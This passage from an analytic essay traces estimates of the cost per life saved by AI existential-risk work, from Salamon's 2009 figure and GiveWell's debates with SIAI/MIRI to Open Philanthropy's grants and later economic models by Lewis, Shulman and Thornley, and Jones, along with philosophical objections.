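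Kaas argued that Karnofsky could get a lower chance than that only from a prior that nearly ruled out such charities in advance. In one of GiveWell's graphs, the estimate lies ten standard deviations above the prior's mean, where the curve is about 10²² times lower than at its peak. Carl Shulman had pointed out that under a normal prior, a result seven standard deviations above the median has a chance of one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. Experience therefore counts more strongly against a normal prior than against a log-normal one, although the prior in the example still gives a charity only about a 1 in 185,000 chance of saving eight lives per dollar.

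Kaas's own bet oversimplifies in Salamon's favor by leaving out the possibility that the work does harm. He also calculated that an asteroid-tracking program had saved about one present life per $10,000, which is worse than bed nets unless future generations count. So large stakes do not guarantee that a project saves many present lives per dollar. Salamon's figure is high because she thought the risk from AI was large and the work likely to matter.

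Karnofsky replied that he agreed with Kaas's main conclusion and always had. He said that a huge possible benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor makes the case for it, and that the adjustment defeats only a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong argument for its own impact. He also rejected the claim that a very low prior must be a mistake, because a single observation can overturn one. If someone draws a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, any particular result is almost impossible beforehand, yet people believe the person who reads it out. This is a good answer to the charge that evidence can't change such priors, but it doesn't help Salamon much, because people rarely read out a wrong number, whereas a staff member of a mediocre charity could easily arrive at a large estimate in good faith.

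Steinhardt and Christiano had disagreed over similar priors in 2011, and Kaas and Karnofsky did not settle the matter either, though they agreed that a charity needs a good argument for its effectiveness.

### The 2012 critique and the reply

Karnofsky (2012) explained in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SIAI. He only briefly addressed the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, calling it a form of Pascal's mugging and noting that Vassar and Yudkowsky also rejected it. Most of the critique concerned whether SIAI's plan would work and whether its staff could carry it out.

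SIAI hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at over 90% if SIAI built such an AI and switched it on, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He also thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

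Salamon's calculation can account for both doubts. If the chance of managing safeguards is 10% instead of 40%, and the chance that current work decides the matter is ten times smaller, her result falls 40-fold to 0.2 lives per dollar, or $5 per life. Karnofsky gave his figures as minimums and may have been much more pessimistic, but at face value they still make SIAI look like a bargain.

Karnofsky's remaining objection was potentially more damaging to the estimate. He distinguished "tools" from "agents", which carry out their own plans. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky argued that a very powerful AI could work as a tool and would be much safer that way. He thought that SIAI, by encouraging work on agents, was probably making a disaster more likely. If so, a donation increases the expected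 number of deaths. Salamon's factors can't represent that harm, and multiplying by 7 billion makes it larger.

Karnofsky also judged that SIAI itself had few impressive achievements or endorsements. Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but he could find no public statement by either man endorsing its specific views. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no good evidence for that. He warned that people estimating a project's chances tend to think of organizations they have heard of, which are mostly the successful ones. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund and wait for something better, an option Salamon had left out of her talk.

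Supporters could not easily supply the missing numbers. In a discussion of research on making AI safer (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SIAI, said it was hard to assess the exact value of AI safety tools because nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed them.

Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, had read a draft. He said the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered clearly in SIAI's writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the Institute's advisors when he took over and hearing from most of them that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organization himself and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. Less than a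 year earlier, Rain and Vassar had applied the figure of eight lives per dollar to SIAI.

In his full reply, Muehlhauser defended the mission and argued that reforming SIAI would be easier than starting again. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard but thought that not trying would be worse. He also cited Yudkowsky's answer that building a safe tool would need the same experts. He listed projects that SIAI could probably do better than the Future of Humanity Institute, such as a scholarly wiki on AI risk and an account of the open problems in Friendly AI. A donor could judge whether SIAI finished these projects, but not how much they would reduce the risk.

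### The 2014 conversation

Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky on 16 January 2014. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), all three rejected multiplying huge benefits by tiny probabilities. They also agreed that a cause is a better use of money when others neglect it. Karnofsky complained that many supporters had concluded from the size of the future that existential risk mattered most, without checking whether the area was neglected. He guessed that it was, and that there was "not nearly enough funding there". He was less sure than the other two about how much it matters to bring future people into existence, and about how AI would develop, on which he later changed his mind.

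They disagreed about what should replace the multiplication. The transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), shows that Karnofsky preferred to give plausible views of the world nearly equal weight, so that a view couldn't win merely because someone had made up a bigger number for it. Where the numbers rested on solid knowledge, he would let the larger one win. Yudkowsky answered with a lottery ticket that pays its owner a dollar but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing a stranger a million dollars. Each ticket does an average of $10 of harm for $1 of gain, yet people who discount small probabilities will keep buying them. Karnofsky thought his distinction between solid and shaky probabilities handled this case, since the lottery's odds are known.

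Yudkowsky added that the problem didn't trouble him much in practice, because he put the probability of the AI scenario he feared at over 50%. For him, as for Salamon in 2009, the case for working on AI did not depend on a tiny chance of disaster. Karnofsky doubted that anyone knew enough about the future of AI to give such a figure, and they still disagreed about that when the meeting ended.

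## Later estimates and how the reasoning is judged now

By early 2015, about a year after that meeting, Karnofsky had come to see AI as a real risk. He was then running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, and in 2016 he made AI risk one of its priorities. He explained the change that September in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

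In 2012, Karnofsky took the lack of expert support for the Institute as strong evidence against it. He assumed that computer scientists had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. His best guess was that these concerned the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the risk and were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

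Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because of the reception of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risk from AI. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, since MIRI had been arguing something similar for years with little success. Instead, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines goals that match human values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling. No AI researcher he read used his own argument about tools. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and concluded that it might make agents easier to build than tools.

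He mainly changed his view of the risk and of the experts' silence. He still thought "Pascal's mugging" was a bad form of argument, but he now believed that staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute rarely used it. They generally gave positive reasons for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%.

Karnofsky had distrusted any plan that relied on reasoning alone, without repeated trial and correction. After studying the history of philanthropy, he thought such plans succeeded often enough to be worth trying. In Open Philanthropy's summary of the essay, he wrote that simple arguments with surprising conclusions deserve serious attention until someone finds a flaw. In GiveWell's 2011 formula, this part of his change of mind would mean assuming a smaller error in speculative estimates and so giving them more weight, though Karnofsky did not put it that way. He was not certain he had been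 right to change his mind.

### The grants to MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors included Christiano and Steinhardt, who had disagreed about eight lives per dollar in 2011, and Amodei, who had worked out the formula for GiveWell. Eight outside academics also reviewed some of the papers, and MIRI (2016) described their reviews as "generally negative". Open Philanthropy compared the total output it had examined to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

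MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weaker evidence about the research than they seem, but a funder then has little other evidence.

Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff, partly to judge whether an additional researcher would contribute much, which is the question about marginal value that Salamon's calculation left out. The answer was discouraging enough that Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still recommended the smaller sum because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more technical people working on the problem, and thought MIRI deserved support for its early work. Part of the money compensated MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the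 review.

Larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two. In 2020 it recommended $7.7 million, an amount based on a committee's combined judgments. The four grants total about $14.6 million. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from early 2016, Karnofsky had rated the cause's importance as extremely high and its tractability, meaning how much progress money can buy, as reasonable. Salamon had tried to capture something close to tractability with her 30%, but Karnofsky did not give a percentage.

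### Estimates that leave out future generations

Several people have since estimated the value of preventing a catastrophe without giving any value to future generations. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) examined whether reducing this risk still made sense for people who see no value in creating new lives. He calculated that if everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed that the risk of extinction from all causes was 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and that $1 billion would cut one year's risk by a hundredth.

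Lewis's model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, or about $300,000 per life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000 per year. The average overstates the cost for someone who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation. The model's expected benefit from $1 billion was 330,000 years, which is about $3,000 per year and $100,000 per life. The average is higher because dividing by an uncertain benefit gives a few very high costs. Lewis concluded that the work compared well with additional health spending in rich countries but not with the best global health programs.

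Even at $100,000, saving a life costs about 800,000 times as much as in Salamon's estimate. A factor of about 4,600 comes from the risk, since her figures imply a 46% chance of catastrophe at any future date without the current work, compared with 0.01% in a single year. Most of the rest comes from the effect of spending. Salamon's figures imply that about $65 million removes a sixth of the risk, about 250 times as much per dollar as Lewis assumed. Lewis took his figure from a study of biological risks by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie and warned that a lot depended on it.

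Carl Shulman, who had defended explicit estimates on LessWrong, later made a similar case for government spending with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Their paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, uses Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%.

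They then considered a ten-year package of measures costing under $400 billion, and assumed it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points:

- The package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

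The benefit exceeds the cost even on these cautious assumptions. But if the package lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points, or 0.08 counting only living Americans, its cost would exceed its benefit. Shulman and Thornley defended the 0.1 points with a thought experiment about many possible worlds that fit the evidence. They thought it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they called "a low bar". They thought 0.5 points more realistic. Either figure may be right, but the thought experiment only restates the assumption. The package includes far more than AI work, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so their result does not give a separate return on AI safety.

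A good investment for a government can still be a poor one for a donor. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide, at up to $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American regulators but expensive compared with bed nets.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asked what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

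For the best share of income to spend, s, his model gives:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1% and V is 180, all of which Jones considered low, the share is about 1.8% of GDP.

In Jones's full model, the risk is again 1%, spread over ten years. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

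The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation of life. Spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP. After adjusting for the ten-year wait, he values a life at about 120 years of consumption, which in his model equals GDP, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of the cost. His equations appear to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. Correcting this would reduce the 1.8% in the simpler calculation to about 0.2%. In the full model, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. At a 5% risk, with everything else the same, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth, and some spending would make sense.

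| | Risk | Spending | Assumed effect | Implied cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon | 46% from AI, at any date | About $65 million | Removes a sixth | 12.5 cents |
| Lewis | 0.01% from all causes, in one year | $1 billion | Removes a hundredth | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1.85% from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, in ten years | $400 billion | Removes about a twentieth | Up to $80,000 |
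| Jones, main case | 1% from AI, in ten years | 15.8% of GDP a year | Removes a third | About $27 million |

Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of American GDP, or over $310 billion a year. He could still be right, but the model supports that figure only if the risk is higher than 1% or spending reduces it more effectively than he assumed. He had no data on how well spending would work, so in his simulations it was equally likely to remove any share of the risk from zero to 100%.

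In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached an even larger figure without estimating how much spending would reduce the risk. They calculated that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate of it. But they compared a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees safety. Society's willingness to pay a lot for guaranteed safety doesn't show that anyone can provide it, so their conclusion that there is "colossal" underinvestment in AI safety needs a further argument.

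Another economic study, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. The same objection applies to Salamon's estimate of an 80% chance that AI without safeguards kills us.

### How a funder uses rough calculations

Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes how its staff multiply rough guesses when choosing grants in global health and farm animal welfare. A global health grant usually has to produce value worth about 2,000 times its cost, with a year of healthy life valued at $100,000. The usual limit is therefore about $50 per healthy year, and even the $3,000 implied by Lewis's expected benefit is 60 times that.

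In one example, staff considered a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an additional treatment for tuberculosis. They estimated that 3.3 million patients would take it and that it would lower their death rate by 0.6 percentage points, preventing about 19,900 deaths a year. They gave the research a 40% chance of success and assumed that the grant would make the treatment available a year sooner. The estimated benefit was about 3,000 times the cost, or roughly $880 per life saved.

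The one-year assumption plays the same role as Salamon's 30%, but it is more modest because it means someone else would eventually have paid for the research. The staff also divided the benefit by the full $7 million cost of the research and rollout. Dividing by only their own $320,000 would have made the grant look 22 times better, a mistake similar to the one Salamon's supporters made when they credited SIAI with the return on a whole field's work.

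More than a year after the grant, the staff lowered the chance of success to 30%, raised the speedup to three years and allowed ten more years for doctors to adopt the drug. Some of these changes came from learning more about the field. An earlier trial had already shown promising effects on infection and lung damage, whereas nobody can run a small trial of preventing extinction. Even for health grants, Open Philanthropy weighs the leaders' record and considerations that are hard to quantify alongside the calculation.

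### Objections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates of this kind are often too high by many orders of magnitude, though he is mainly concerned with estimates that count future generations. Bostrom had claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ people over the next billion years. Thorstad replied that humanity would have to survive every century of that period. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to keep the risk per century below about two in a million, and nobody alive today can control the risks of distant centuries.

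Thorstad also objected that people saved from one catastrophe may soon die in another. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had estimated that spending on biological risks could save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5 in the most favorable of their three models. Thorstad assumed a total existential risk of 20% per century, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the spending reduced the risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000. Finally, he objected that birth rates are falling, so only 20 to 30 billion more people may ever be born.

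These objections make little difference to a count of living people. Falling birth rates don't affect it, because everyone in the count has already been born. Other catastrophes matter only if they happen while those people are alive. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of one within 32.5 years is about 7%, so allowing for it would reduce Salamon's total by at most 7%. Thorstad's point about distant centuries applies a little more, because Salamon's 80% chance that someone builds AI has no end date, and current work may do little about an AI that arrives in 300 years.

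A summary of a related argument from the Oxford Uehiro Centre shows why the two kinds of count differ so much. If every century carries the same risk and has the same value, reducing this century's risk can't be worth more than one century of human life. The summary calls this "nothing to sneeze at, but hardly astronomical". Salamon's estimate is already within that limit.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas raised a problem for expected value itself. Beckstead had argued with Karnofsky about muggings in 2010 and later led the investigation for the 2016 grant to MIRI. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the chance that the ticket works. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket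 is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

They prove that every theory for comparing such gambles has at least one of three defects:

- It is reckless, and gives up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of an enormous one.
- It is timid, and sometimes refuses a slightly riskier gamble however much larger the prize.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

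Relying on expected value is reckless when the value at stake has no upper limit. Counting only living people limits it to about 7 billion lives, so the most extreme cases can't arise. To match a charity that saves a life for $1,000, a $100 gift would need at least a 1 in 70 billion chance of preventing extinction.

The probability still depends on whose decision it is. By Salamon's estimate, the whole program has a 7.7% chance of making the difference, but a single $100 gift has only about a 1 in 9 million chance. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would reject that gift, yet might approve the whole program, which consists of about 650,000 such gifts. This seems a good reason to judge the program as a whole, if the 7.7% is sound.

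*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a solution to Pascal's mugging that keeps standard decision theory. It adapts the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that betting on one god may offend another. A similar worry applies to small donations if the work is about as likely to backfire as to help.

### The 2009 figures today

Salamon's estimate of an 80% chance that someone eventually builds AI looks cautious now. Shulman and Thornley note that recent progress has exceeded almost all expectations, and they cite a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2059.

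Salamon was much more pessimistic about the danger than most researchers have been since. Jones cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. The respondents' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. Salamon's figures imply about 38%, even with the current work. Replacing that 38% with 5% to 10%, while keeping the cost and proportional effect the same, gives one to two lives per dollar.

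The surveys don't support a figure as high as Salamon's. They are weak evidence, though, because researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Karnofsky had also concluded by 2016 that no academic field had real expertise on the subject.

The implied cost of $65 million has held up less well. If AI safety needs the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for a decade, Salamon's own probabilities give about $19 per life. With a total risk of 5% to 10%, the cost rises to between $70 and $140 per life. This would still be far less than the $5,000 per life that Thorstad, citing GiveWell, gives for bed nets. To match bed nets in a world of 8 billion people, the $10 billion would have to lower the risk by 0.025 percentage points, or 1/200 of a 5% risk. None of these estimates includes a measurement of what past spending achieved.

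MIRI's history gives some evidence about the 30% chance that current work makes the difference. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when very few others did, and with inspiring researchers who went on to do useful work. Karnofsky thought that much of the attention the risk had received by 2016 was due to the effective altruism community. The early work probably influenced the field, though perhaps more by drawing attention to the risk than through its technical results. This evidence doesn't show whether that attention improves anyone's chance of survival.

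The early advocacy may also have done harm. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association with MIRI. It thought more such harm was possible.
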